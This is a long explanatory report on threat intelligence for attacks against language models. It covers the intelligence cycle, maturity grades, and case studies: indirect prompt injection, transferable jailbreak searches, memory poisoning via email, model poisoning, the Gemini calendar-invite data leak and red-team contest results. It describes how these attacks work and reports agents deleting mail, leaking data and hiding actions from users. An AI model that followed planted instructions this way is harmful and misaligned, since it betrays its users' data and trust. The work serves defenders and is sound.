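# Threat Intelligence on Attacks Against Language Models: Finding, Documenting and Disclosing Techniques Before They Spread

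## What threat intelligence on language-model attacks is

Threat intelligence is information about attackers and their methods, collected and analysed to help defenders decide what to do. Its methods come from military and state intelligence, and governments and companies have long applied it to attacks on computer networks. Attacks on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, email assistants and coding agents, are a newer subject. These models take instructions in ordinary language, so an attacker who can get text into a model's input can try to instruct it too.

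*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards institute NIST, defines threat intelligence as threat information that analysts have combined, interpreted or enriched enough to support a decision. *Cyber threat intelligence*, a topic page from the engineers' association IEEE, similarly classes a list of malicious internet addresses as data, and an assessment of who is likely to attack a given organisation, and how, as intelligence. By the same distinction, ten thousand attack prompts copied from a forum are only data. They yield intelligence when analysts find that one of the methods works against a company's own assistant, and that limiting what the assistant may send would contain the damage.

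### The intelligence cycle

Intelligence teams describe their work as a cycle. The UK government's *Cyber Threat Intelligence in Government* (2019) divides the cycle into five phases: direction, collection, processing, analysis and dissemination. The Bank of England's *Understanding Cyber Threat Intelligence Operations* treats processing as part of collection and ends the cycle with a review. A company whose email assistant summarises incoming mail and can send replies could use the same cycle to study attacks on that assistant.

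The first step is direction, in which the people who will use the intelligence state what they need to know. They might ask how a stranger's email could make the assistant send out internal documents. The UK government's guide calls direction the most important step because it drives all the later ones. A vague question, such as "What are the risks of AI?", produces a lot of reading that nobody can act on.

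The next phase is collection, which draws on research papers, public demonstrations, forums where people trade attack prompts, and the company's own logs. According to the Bank of England's guide, this phase usually takes the largest share of the budget, and too much material can overwhelm the analysts. In the processing phase, software therefore filters the material, removes duplicates and puts it into a common format.

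In analysis, the team works out what the material means for its own system, such as whether a method works on the company's assistant and what permissions it would exploit. Automated tools can filter out some of the material, but people still have to judge the rest.

The results then go to different readers in different forms. Senior managers need a strategic assessment to help them decide, for instance, whether to let the assistant send mail at all. Security managers need an operational account of the likely methods, and the staff who run the filters need tactical details they can load into them. Finally, the readers report back to the analysts. If a new filter rule blocks ordinary customers' mail, the analysts need to know so that they can account for it in the next round of questions.

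The Bank of England warns that in practice the phases differ greatly in length and teams move back and forth between them, for example when a first analysis exposes a gap in the data. Intelligence does not stop an attack by itself, and the UK government advises its departments to have mature monitoring and incident management in place before they invest in threat intelligence.

### Techniques, indicators, flaws and incidents

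Analysts need to know what kind of thing a report describes. A technique is a general way of attacking. An indicator is an observable trace which suggests that an attack is coming, under way or already over. Johnson and colleagues give as examples a suspicious domain name, the digital fingerprint of a malicious file and the subject line of a malicious email. An incident is an event in the world. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared system of reporting problems in AI, defines the remaining terms. Its broadest term is "flaw". It gives "hazard" and "vulnerability" the same definition, but different people use each word.

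| Term | Meaning | In the case of the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | A general way of attacking | Hiding instructions in an incoming email |
| Indicator | An observable trace that suggests an attack | One particular hidden sentence, or the address to which it directs documents |
| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a violation of its safety or security policy | The assistant follows instructions in strangers' mail |
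| Hazard (safety engineers) or vulnerability (security professionals) | Conditions that may lead to an incident | The same behaviour, combined with permission to send mail unasked |
| Incident | A real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | A stranger's email has made the assistant send out a contract |

Disputes over these words can be expensive. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac et al., 2024) recounts the case of Ray, software for running AI workloads. In late 2023 its developers dealt with several newly discovered vulnerabilities. One of them, a missing authorisation check, was left out of security scans because people disagreed over whether it was a feature or a vulnerability. Unknown attackers used it for seven months to steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion in machines and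 computing time. The attack targeted the infrastructure around AI rather than a model's behaviour, but the same lesson applies to models. With a category as wide as "flaw", people can circulate a warning while they still disagree about what to call the problem.

### The main kinds of attack

Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker instead of the developer or user. It works because a language model processes its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. Researchers were testing such inputs by 2022.

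Indirect injection arrives through content that the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a file. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example. A user asks an assistant to summarise a web page. Someone has put a comment in the page's source code with an instruction to reply only with the word "APPROVED". Browsers do not display the comment, but the assistant receives it with the rest of the source code. If the assistant obeys, the user gets that one word instead of a summary. An attacker could use the same route to tell the assistant to forward a file, even though the user asked only for a summary.

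A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safety training or filters should refuse. The model's own user usually writes it. Sources disagree on whether jailbreaking is a kind of prompt injection. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) reserves "prompt injection" for instructions that come in through outside data, whereas OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of security risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of it. Totals from the two schemes are therefore not comparable. McHugh's *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) more usefully divides attacks by what the attacker has to overcome. Some attacks must defeat the model's training to refuse, while others only misuse permissions the system already has. For example, if an assistant is already allowed to send mail, an attacker doesn't have to overcome a refusal to make it send some. A filter that looks for forbidden topics is unlikely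 to catch this second kind of attack.

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data, either to make the model worse in general or to plant a specific behaviour, such as one that appears only when a certain trigger is present. "Knowledge base poisoning" sounds similar but refers to planting documents in a store that a finished model searches. *SoK* (2026), a classification of prompt injections, therefore treats it as a delivery channel, separate from attacks on training. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) criticises NIST's official taxonomy for describing identical attacks under "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs", and for giving model poisoning three separate identifiers. Counting the entries in such a list therefore overstates the number of distinct attacks.

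### Two meanings of "ahead of adoption"

Intelligence is most valuable early. A warning that comes before many attackers use a technique gives defenders time to prepare, and one that comes before many people use the threatened system lets designers change it while changes are still easy and nobody depends on it.

A company can be early in one sense but not the other. EchoLeak, which McHugh analyses in detail, was an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An email carried instructions that caused the assistant to leak data it could already access. A company that read the technical account before criminals copied the method was early in the first sense, but late in the second because Copilot was already a commercial product in offices.

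Attackers may not wait for a product to become popular before targeting it. McHugh describes a malware sample, found in the wild, that contained text meant to make AI malware-analysis tools judge the file harmless. Such tools presumably have far fewer users than an office assistant, yet at least one attacker was already targeting them. A single attempt is weak evidence of a trend.

### Why methods from software security need changing

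Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, judge that conventional threat intelligence is a solid foundation but was not designed for risks specific to AI. The intelligence cycle works well enough for AI, but there are problems with the conventional assumptions about what a weakness is and what a fix does.

A vulnerability in ordinary software can usually be traced to faulty code, which the vendor then patches. A language model learns its tendency to follow planted instructions, so there is no line of code to correct. Early writers compared prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a database mistakes a visitor's input for a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately. McHugh reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers the comparison dangerous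 because it encourages defenders to expect a similar fix. Current models have no built-in distinction between data and instructions, so some of the risk may never go away.

Indicators are also much less useful against these attacks. The fingerprint of a malicious file identifies every exact copy of it, but an attacker can paraphrase an instruction written in ordinary language, translate it, encode it or split it across several documents, and the model may still act on it. Chang and colleagues point out that a model may be able to decode text that the filter in front of it cannot. McHugh proposes labelling attacks by intent, meaning the tool or effect the attacker is after, so that two analysts can recognise the same attack in texts that share no words. That seems right for analysis, but it doesn't explain how a filter would recognise intent.

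Even text that exactly matches a known attack may not be evidence of one. Suppose a document contains a request to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user asked only for a summary, a model that sends the report has followed an attacker's instruction. If the user asked the model to carry out the document's instructions, sending the report is correct. Chang and colleagues conclude that analysts must classify an injection together with the user's task and the system's rules about whom to trust. This makes indicators harder to share, because a suspicious sentence has to come with that context, whereas a malicious file is malicious on every computer.

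Another difference is who needs to be warned. Longpre and colleagues describe "universal flaws", which can affect many general-purpose AI systems at once. Shared code libraries create a partly similar problem in software, but a vendor can check whether its product contains the affected library. With models, the same input may work on systems from developers who share no code, and the only way to find out is to try it. Developers who receive a report do not pass it on to others by default, so the finder has to contact each one. This complicates coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells those who can fix a flaw and agrees with them on when to make it public.

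Threat intelligence also includes checking whether a fix holds. Chang and colleagues give the example of a defence that limits what untrusted content can make an assistant do. An attacker can get round it by planting a rule in the assistant's long-term memory, which the assistant may treat as trusted guidance in a later session. The attack then succeeds even though the defence worked as designed. Such gaps may not show up in test results. The same researchers examined nine prompt-injection benchmarks and found that 13% of the possible pairings of attack properties were missing from all of them. A low success rate on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe from prompt injection in general.

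The technique is a better unit of intelligence than the individual prompt because a description of how an attack works stays useful longer. A prompt may stop working after the next model update or reappear in different words.

### Three grades of evidence

Some techniques have worked only in a laboratory, and others have already served criminals. MITRE ATLAS, an open knowledge base of attack techniques against AI systems run by the US non-profit MITRE, began to record this difference in September 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) sets out three grades of "technique maturity":

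- **Feasible:** researchers have made the technique work in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** a red team (people with permission to attack a system in order to test it) or a public demonstration has made it work on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- **Realized:** an attacker has used it in a real incident.

By May 2026, users of ATLAS could filter its matrix of techniques by grade. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) presents this filter as a way to set priorities between emerging and mature threats.

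The grades are useful as long as the analyst remembers that they measure evidence, not danger. A single incident is enough for Realized, regardless of how common the technique is or how much damage it did. By these definitions, EchoLeak is at least Demonstrated. The malware sample points to Realized, since the definition requires use by an attacker but not success. A grade of Feasible may mean that no attacker has tried the technique, or that nobody has caught one doing so. The scale tracks adoption only by attackers, so the analyst has to find out separately how many people use the threatened system.

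## What laboratory studies show before an attack is used

### The 2023 warning about indirect injection

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker does not have to be the person typing. Early researchers of prompt injection had assumed that they were the same person.

In this threat model, the attacker has no direct access to the model, and the victim is the application's user. The attacker can plant instructions in a web page or code repository, to be retrieved later by a search or download, or email them to a mailbox that an assistant reads. The attacker can also trick users into pasting the instructions themselves, for instance by adding them to text that users copy from a website. To avoid notice, the attacker may encode the instructions, or plant only a short one that tells the model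 to fetch the rest.

The researchers first built a mock chat application on OpenAI's models. It had tools for searching the web, reading pages, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes, but every tool returned prepared material, so the application couldn't reach a real website or mailbox. They built it before companies had launched products of this kind, and later found that it closely resembled them. They then attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant. Because it could read whatever page the user had open in the browser, they could hide instructions in files on their own computer without publishing anything. They also tested GitHub Copilot, which completes programmers' code. By the time the results came out, Bing Chat already had many users.

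Greshake and colleagues sorted the harms they expected into six groups.

| Harm | What they predicted | What they tried |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Assistants leak personal data, passwords or conversations, by coaxing users to reveal them or, with no human involved, by reading and sending email | Bing Chat and the mock application coaxed a test user to reveal a real name |
| Fraud | Assistants present scam sites as trustworthy or ask for account details | Bing Chat offered a fake gift card and asked the user to verify an account |
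| Intrusion | Attackers use the model as a way into a system: they call its tools, persist in its memory between sessions, alter its code suggestions or send it new orders | The mock application took orders from a mock server, and after a reset picked up the attack again from its notes; Copilot's suggestions changed in small examples, much less reliably in larger programs |
| Malware | Assistants recommend harmful links, and injected text spreads between assistants like a computer worm | Bing Chat recommended such links; the mock application emailed the injected text to the user's contacts |
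| Manipulated content | Assistants give false summaries, spread disinformation, favour one side, hide sources, defame people or slip in undisclosed advertising | Bing Chat gave wrong summaries, denied that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize and avoided *The New York Times* |
| Availability | Attackers make an assistant useless or slow, block one of its tools or corrupt its searches | Bing Chat often timed out when hidden instructions gave it a long background task |

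Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed in a jailbreak, but it followed similar text that arrived through a web page. Its filters evidently checked the user's messages but not the web pages the model read. The attacks also took little skill. Many worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in to show this. A model given only a goal came up with its own pretexts, so the researchers didn't have to script the deception.

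The paper gives no success rates because the researchers considered measuring them across changing conversations a separate problem. They had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, and they never planted an instruction on a public page. Under MITRE ATLAS's later definitions, the results on the mock application would count as Feasible and those on Bing Chat probably as Demonstrated. Only records of real attacks can show whether the six predictions came true.

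### Attacks that carry over between models

Greshake and colleagues wrote their attacks by hand. A few months later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) described a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically. The program adds a string of text to a request that a model would normally refuse, then alters the string step by step, keeping the changes that make the model more likely to comply. It picks promising changes by computing gradients, which estimate from the model's internal values how a small change in the input would affect the output. This requires a copy of the model, so the researchers used the openly available models Vicuna and Guanaco. They searched for strings that worked on several of these models at once and for 25 different harmful requests.

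They then tried the finished strings with 388 test requests on commercial models whose internals they could not see. The table shows the percentage of requests that succeeded.

| Model | Request alone | Best short string | At least one of several strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 1.8 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 8.0 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| PaLM-2 (Google) | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
| Claude Instant 1 (Anthropic) | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
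| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

In the last column, the attacker gets several tries at each request, which is realistic where nothing limits retries. The PaLM-2 figures favor the attacker even more, because the researchers drew eight answers per attempt and counted the attempt as a success if any of them was harmful. Elsewhere in the paper, they give slightly higher totals for the two OpenAI models, 87.9% and 53.6%.

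Zou and colleagues offered a partial explanation for the differences. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it was in some sense a copy of GPT-3.5, and an attack on a copy tends to work on the original. They also suspected that a content filter in Claude's chat interface had stopped some attempts. When the search ran past a certain point, the strings fitted the open models too closely and worked less well on others.

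The finding meant that developers could not protect a model just by keeping its internals secret. Anyone could prepare an attack on a free model and use the same string against products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This is a "universal flaw" in Longpre and colleagues' sense, and one developer's fix would have left the others exposed. Zou and colleagues shared their preliminary results with those three companies and Meta before publication. They expected the published examples to stop working, but did not know whether anyone could adequately fix the underlying weakness.

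The success rates were measured on models from 2023, and analysts should not apply them to current ones. *SoK*, the classification of prompt injections, cites research in which a model's weaknesses depended more on its family and training than on its capability. If that is right, attacks will transfer unevenly between models, and a more capable model will not necessarily resist a given attack better. Analysts who see an attack succeed against one family would then have good reason to test it on another, but they could not reliably predict the result.

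### What researchers have studied and left untested

The literature has since grown too large for analysts to read in full. For *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, four researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract 6,366 mentions of attacks from 932 papers from 2023 to the first half of 2026. They merged these mentions into 2,521 distinct attacks and sorted them into 507 categories. The researchers wrote 106 of the categories themselves, for attacks that seemed possible but that no paper in the collection described.

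Much of the merging combined different names for the same technique. The search method of Zou and colleagues alone appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. An analyst who counts each new name as a new technique will therefore greatly overestimate the number of new techniques.

Human reviewers agreed with 92% of the 200 classifications they checked. In a separate check, the model found 76 of 85 attacks and tended to miss the lesser-known ones. This is a weakness for early warning, because the attacks that matter there are often obscure.

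The researchers then measured how much of this range the standard tests cover. They drew a 24-cell grid of four targets (safety training, tools, private information and the availability of the service) by six kinds of defence that an attack might get around. HarmBench tests jailbreaks, while InjecAgent and AgentDojo test indirect injection against agents, which are models that can use tools. Together these three benchmarks covered at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%), and three more benchmarks added none.

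None of the six benchmarks tested attacks on availability, which Greshake and colleagues had listed as a type of harm in 2023. Yet researchers have published such attacks, including one that made a model produce 46 times as many tokens, the small units of text that providers usually charge for.

The 25% figure depends heavily on how the researchers drew the grid. The six covered cells hold about 80% of the attack categories, because benchmark designers and other researchers have concentrated on the same few areas. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* rejects the 80% figure, arguing that it confuses research attention with the importance of a threat. That objection is fair, but counting every cell equally doesn't measure importance either.

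One of the covered cells also shows a problem with the grid. The cell is for information theft through indirect injection, and the taxonomy lists no attacks in it, even though two benchmarks test for them and EchoLeak was a real example. The researchers presumably classified such attacks as tool hijacking. Chang and colleagues used a different scheme and found a far smaller share missing. The studies all found gaps, but none of these percentages reliably measures their size.

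*SoK* approaches the problem from the attacker's text. A text of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10^250 different forms, so testers can't hope to try them all. The researchers argue that working attacks nevertheless follow a small number of patterns. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, sets aside how the text arrives and what the attacker wants, and divides injections by the part of the text that does the work:

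- the instruction itself
- its apparent source, for example text that imitates the developer's own instructions
- its legibility to anyone or anything inspecting it
- the reason it gives the model to comply
- the situation it sets up, such as an imaginary world or a role for the model to play
- the form of response it demands

The researchers present this list as a hypothesis that new attacks could disprove. To compare it with known attacks, they merged 20 public datasets into 444,498 attack instructions and labelled several thousand of them. Most attacks combined several techniques from only a few of the six groups. Widely used benchmarks for agents left parts of the list untested. In LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack an email assistant, entrants favoured methods that those benchmarks underrepresent.

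A good benchmark score may therefore reflect a product's resistance to attacks that people would not choose. However, the contest is limited evidence of which attacks would succeed. Across LLMail-Inject and one other competition, only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their aim, so a popular method was not necessarily effective.

### The objection that attackers have cheaper methods

Some security specialists doubt that research of this kind describes real threats. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that academics favour sophisticated attacks, while simple ones are enough for criminals. The group included people from Meta and Norton as well as universities. Their paper predates the two 2023 papers and covers machine learning in general.

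They reason that an attacker picks the working method that takes the least money and effort, and that the model is only one part of the system the attacker must defeat. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past checks for automated behaviour, illegitimate accounts and unusual activity before a content classifier makes the final decision. A spammer who fails usually can't tell which layer blocked the attempt, which makes it hard to refine an attack by trial and error.

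Apruzzese and colleagues examined data from a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that criminals use to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. The researchers looked through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that might have been deliberate attempts to evade it. These pages had blurred or cropped logos, altered company names and similar tricks, some of which phishers had used for decades, and showed no sign that anyone had computed a gradient to make them.

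They also examined a contest in which teams disguised phishing pages to get past detectors. Researchers often rate an attack by how few queries it makes to the target. The winners made the fewest, 320, but they were two people and finished on day 42. One person working alone needed 608 queries and finished on day 12. A criminal might well prefer the solo approach, although the comparison exaggerates the winners' effort because they deliberately waited to see how their rivals did.

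The phishing study has a weakness that favours its conclusion. It covered only pages that left the detector unsure, so it would have missed any attack that made the detector confident a page was harmless. The researchers also conceded that they could not be certain how the pages were made. On the slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

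Later papers argue both sides. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS's case studies, and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice. ATLAS's grades now help readers separate such cases from criminal use. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) raises the same objection for network intrusion detection systems, where outsiders can neither see the model nor query it freely. By contrast, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could run much the same search using random changes instead of gradients. That would remove the need for inside access, but the researchers assumed this without demonstrating it.

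The objection hardly applies to Greshake and colleagues, who computed no gradients and wrote their attacks in ordinary sentences. They also argued that criminals would have an economic reason to use such cheap methods, which is the same reasoning Apruzzese and colleagues apply.

It is stronger against Zou and colleagues, whose method takes computing power and expertise. Where their strings failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request by hand and got nearly all of them through. Zou and colleagues also acknowledged that publishing their attack would do little additional harm for the time being, because handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating widely. Still, lack of access to a closed model does not stop an attacker who can prepare the attack on an open one. Most attackers wouldn't have to compute anything either, since they could paste a published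 string until developers blocked it.

The objection holds up well as a complaint about where researchers spend their time. Two in five of the papers that *Talk is (Not) Cheap* draws on mention the method of Zou and colleagues, though many probably use it only as a baseline. Attacks on safety training account for 84% of all attack mentions. Their share of distinct attacks has fallen from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026, as more researchers have turned to agents and their tools.

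### Possibility and likelihood

A laboratory result shows that an attack is possible for someone with a particular kind of access to a particular system. For example, Greshake and colleagues built a worm and showed that an application that could read mail, look up contacts and send messages would pass an attacker's text on to other people. The company with the email assistant could compare those permissions with its own assistant's. If its assistant had to show users every message before sending it, the result would not apply directly, and the company would need to test whether users noticed anything odd.

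A preprint can be enough to show that an attack is possible if other people can repeat the experiment, even though some schemes for ranking threat reports give preprints a low credibility score. Greshake and colleagues released their mock applications and prompts so that others could repeat their work, but warned that they could not guarantee the same results on Bing Chat, which Microsoft could change at any time.

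The company could not estimate the likelihood of an attack from the experiment, because that depends on what attackers stand to gain and what easier methods they have, and the researchers measured neither. A lack of known attacks in early 2023 would not have shown that attacks were unlikely, since there were few such assistants to attack. A team still deciding whether its assistant may send mail unasked has good reason to withhold that permission simply because an attack is possible, as this is easy to do before launch. A security team choosing among a dozen threats to a finished product needs evidence of what attackers are actually doing.

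## Demonstrations on real products and public attack competitions

A laboratory result does not establish whether an attack would work on a finished product. Researchers choose the model's tools and permissions, and they often leave out the filters and confirmation boxes that a company would add. A demonstration on a real product tests the model, tools, permissions and safeguards together. The product may prevent harm after the model obeys a planted instruction, or it may leak data even when the model behaves correctly.

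Developers also test their own products. In 2025 Anthropic tried 123 test cases, covering 29 attack scenarios, on a version of its model Claude that operates a web browser. With safety measures switched off, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. Customers use the product with those measures on, so this figure is closer to a laboratory result. In one successful attack, an email that imitated an employer's request to tidy the mailbox led Claude to delete the user's messages without asking.

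### The Gemini calendar invitation

In January 2026 the security company Miggo disclosed a flaw in Gemini, Google's assistant, which can read a user's Google Calendar and add events to it. The attacker controlled only the description of a calendar invitation. According to the security news site The Hacker News, the attacker wrote instructions there in ordinary language and sent the invitation to the target.

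Nothing happened until the user asked Gemini a routine question, such as whether they had any meetings on Tuesday. To answer, Gemini loaded the relevant events, including the attacker's, and followed the attacker's instructions. It summarised the user's private meetings for a particular day and created a new event with the summary in its description. The user saw only a harmless reply. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could open the new event and read the summary.

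Miggo's head of research said the attack worked "without any direct user interaction". The user did not have to click anything, but did have to ask Gemini about the calendar, so the invitation would not have worked against someone who never asked.

Users want Gemini to read their calendars and create events, and the attack needed no other permissions. The data left through an ordinary calendar entry, which a filter for outgoing mail or suspicious links would not have checked. The company with the email assistant should therefore list every place the assistant can write to, including shared calendars and documents, and find out who else can read each one.

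Miggo reported the flaw privately, and Google verified it and added mitigations, according to CyberInsider. Defenders also need to know what those mitigations changed. A reworded invitation might still work if Google only blocked this kind of wording, but rewording alone would not be enough if Gemini now requires confirmation before it creates an event that outsiders can see. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* describes a different attack using invitations, in which researchers hid instructions in an event's title and got Gemini to leak emails and control smart-home devices. Google says it has fixed that flaw too. Analysts should keep watching invitations as a delivery route even after both fixes, since two teams found separate ways to use them.

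### Four findings in July 2026

Four pieces of research on AI agents appeared within about ten days in July 2026, and Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, argued that they all exposed the same flaw. Vedomosti's *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* (2026), a Russian summary of that article, links them to what security writers call the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker may need only one malicious message to steal confidential information. The Gemini flaw fits this description exactly, but the July findings fit it much less well.

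The security company Manifold found that other browser extensions could start tasks in Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension. Claude for Chrome starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks on part of Claude's website, but it did not check whether a person had made the click, so any other extension able to run scripts on that site could fake a click. Three of the nine tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar. The user has to approve the task by default, but it runs silently in the mode that lets Claude act without asking.

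The attacker cannot write new instructions for Claude, because Anthropic limited outside callers to the nine tasks after an earlier flaw. Manifold classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection, but this is a loose use of the term because the model receives one of Anthropic's own prompts. For the same reason, a model better at recognising malicious text would not help. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the fault appears with all three Claude models the extension offers.

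The second finding concerned assistants that keep a memory between sessions. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built MemGhost, a program that writes a single email to plant a false memory. The attack succeeded only if the assistant stored the memory, did not reveal this to the user, and acted differently in a later session because of it. The attacker could not see the result and try again, so the researchers trained MemGhost beforehand on their own imitation of such an assistant.

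The researchers then used a working mail server to test 56 new cases. The attack succeeded in 49 of them (87.5%) against the personal assistant OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, and in 40 (71.4%) against an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code and running on Sonnet 4.6. They assumed that users don't routinely read their assistant's memory, which seems realistic. The attack doesn't need a way to send data out, because a false fact or preference can do damage on its own.

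The third was an attack on training. Katie Paxton-Fear, of Manchester Metropolitan University and the security company Semgrep, poisoned a model that anyone can download and modify. According to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, she needed ten training examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make it reliably write code that would let attackers run commands on someone else's machine. Vedomosti reports fewer than ten examples. The attack involves no private data or malicious message, but the attacker has to get somebody to use the altered model.

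PromptArmor, another security company, counted changes to connectors rather than carrying out an attack. Connectors let ChatGPT and Claude act in other applications. *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports about 6,700 changes over six weeks, an average of one every nine minutes. Some changes gave a connector new powers, such as permission to write data, so a company may approve a connector that later becomes able to do more. The average covers all the connectors counted, so it doesn't show how often any one company's connectors change.

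One way to test the claim of a shared flaw is to ask whether the same remedy would work in every case.

| Case | What goes wrong | A plausible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome | The extension accepts a faked click | Check that a person made the click |
| MemGhost | The assistant stores a stranger's claims as its own memory | Record where each memory came from, and ask before saving it |
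| Poisoned model | Training plants a hidden behaviour | Control who trains the model and on what data |
| Changing connectors | Permissions grow after a company has approved them | Require new approval for new permissions |

None of these remedies would do much for the other cases. All four findings involve trust in something that nobody has checked properly, whether a click, a memory, a model or an updated connector, but the same is true of a large part of computer security, so this gives a defender little guidance. Constantin's article is more convincing as a warning that people are connecting agents to their accounts before developers have secured them.

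A narrower claim, that agent products from different companies share a flaw, has better support. In August 2026 Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, founders of Stealth, presented faults in agent software from Amazon, Google and Vercel. Normally the model asks for a tool and the surrounding software runs it. In all three companies' products, this software also accepted forged requests because it did not check that they came from the model. Attackers needed a different kind of access for each product. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools Without Running* (2026) explains that in several of the attacks the model never ran, so its training and instructions could not have stopped them.

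Elad Meged of Novee Security tested coding agents from three vendors, including Claude Code Action, which Anthropic patched repeatedly. In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026), he calls prompt injection "just the delivery mechanism" and blames how the software around the model decides what to trust. If he is right, testing the model alone will miss many of a product's most important flaws.

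### Attack competitions

A single demonstration gives little idea of how often the same attack would fail. Public competitions measure this, though usually with simulated tools instead of finished products.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest that the testing company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents based on 22 models, without knowing which model each agent used. In each of the 44 scenarios, the agent had a job, simulated tools and a set of rules, and participants tried to make it commit a specified violation. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to obtain the records of someone other than the current user. Participants could type to an agent directly or, in some scenarios, plant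 instructions in data that it read. Software judged the entries first, and government experts could review appeals. Prizes totaled $171,800.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, a rate of about 3.4% per attempt. The paper reports an average of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, which can each contain several attempts. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, although the two figures come from partly different scenarios. Every model eventually failed on every type of violation the organisers set for it.

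Gray Swan followed this with a contest limited to indirect injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. This time, an attack usually counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final answer that did not reveal it. There were 8,648 successes, or 3.2% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

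The two contests had similar overall attack success rates, but their rules, models and scenarios differed, so the similarity doesn't show that security stayed the same. The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. In the second contest, participants could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Of the 67,634 attacks they submitted, 12.8% succeeded, four times the rate per attempt.

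For threat intelligence, the most useful result may be how attacks carried over between models. Dziemian and colleagues replayed a selection of successful attacks on all the models. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, while those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never succeeded on Opus. An attack that works on the most resistant model is therefore a reason to warn everyone else. One participant produced 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls. Together, they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

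Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week public contest against production agents, the software that customers use. Its results could combine the scale of a competition with the realism of a product demonstration.

### One attempt and many

An attacker can usually try again, so a success rate of 3.4% is less reassuring than it may sound. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to the rates from the two contests.

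| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5, second contest) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 3.4% (all models, first contest) | 29% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, second contest) | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

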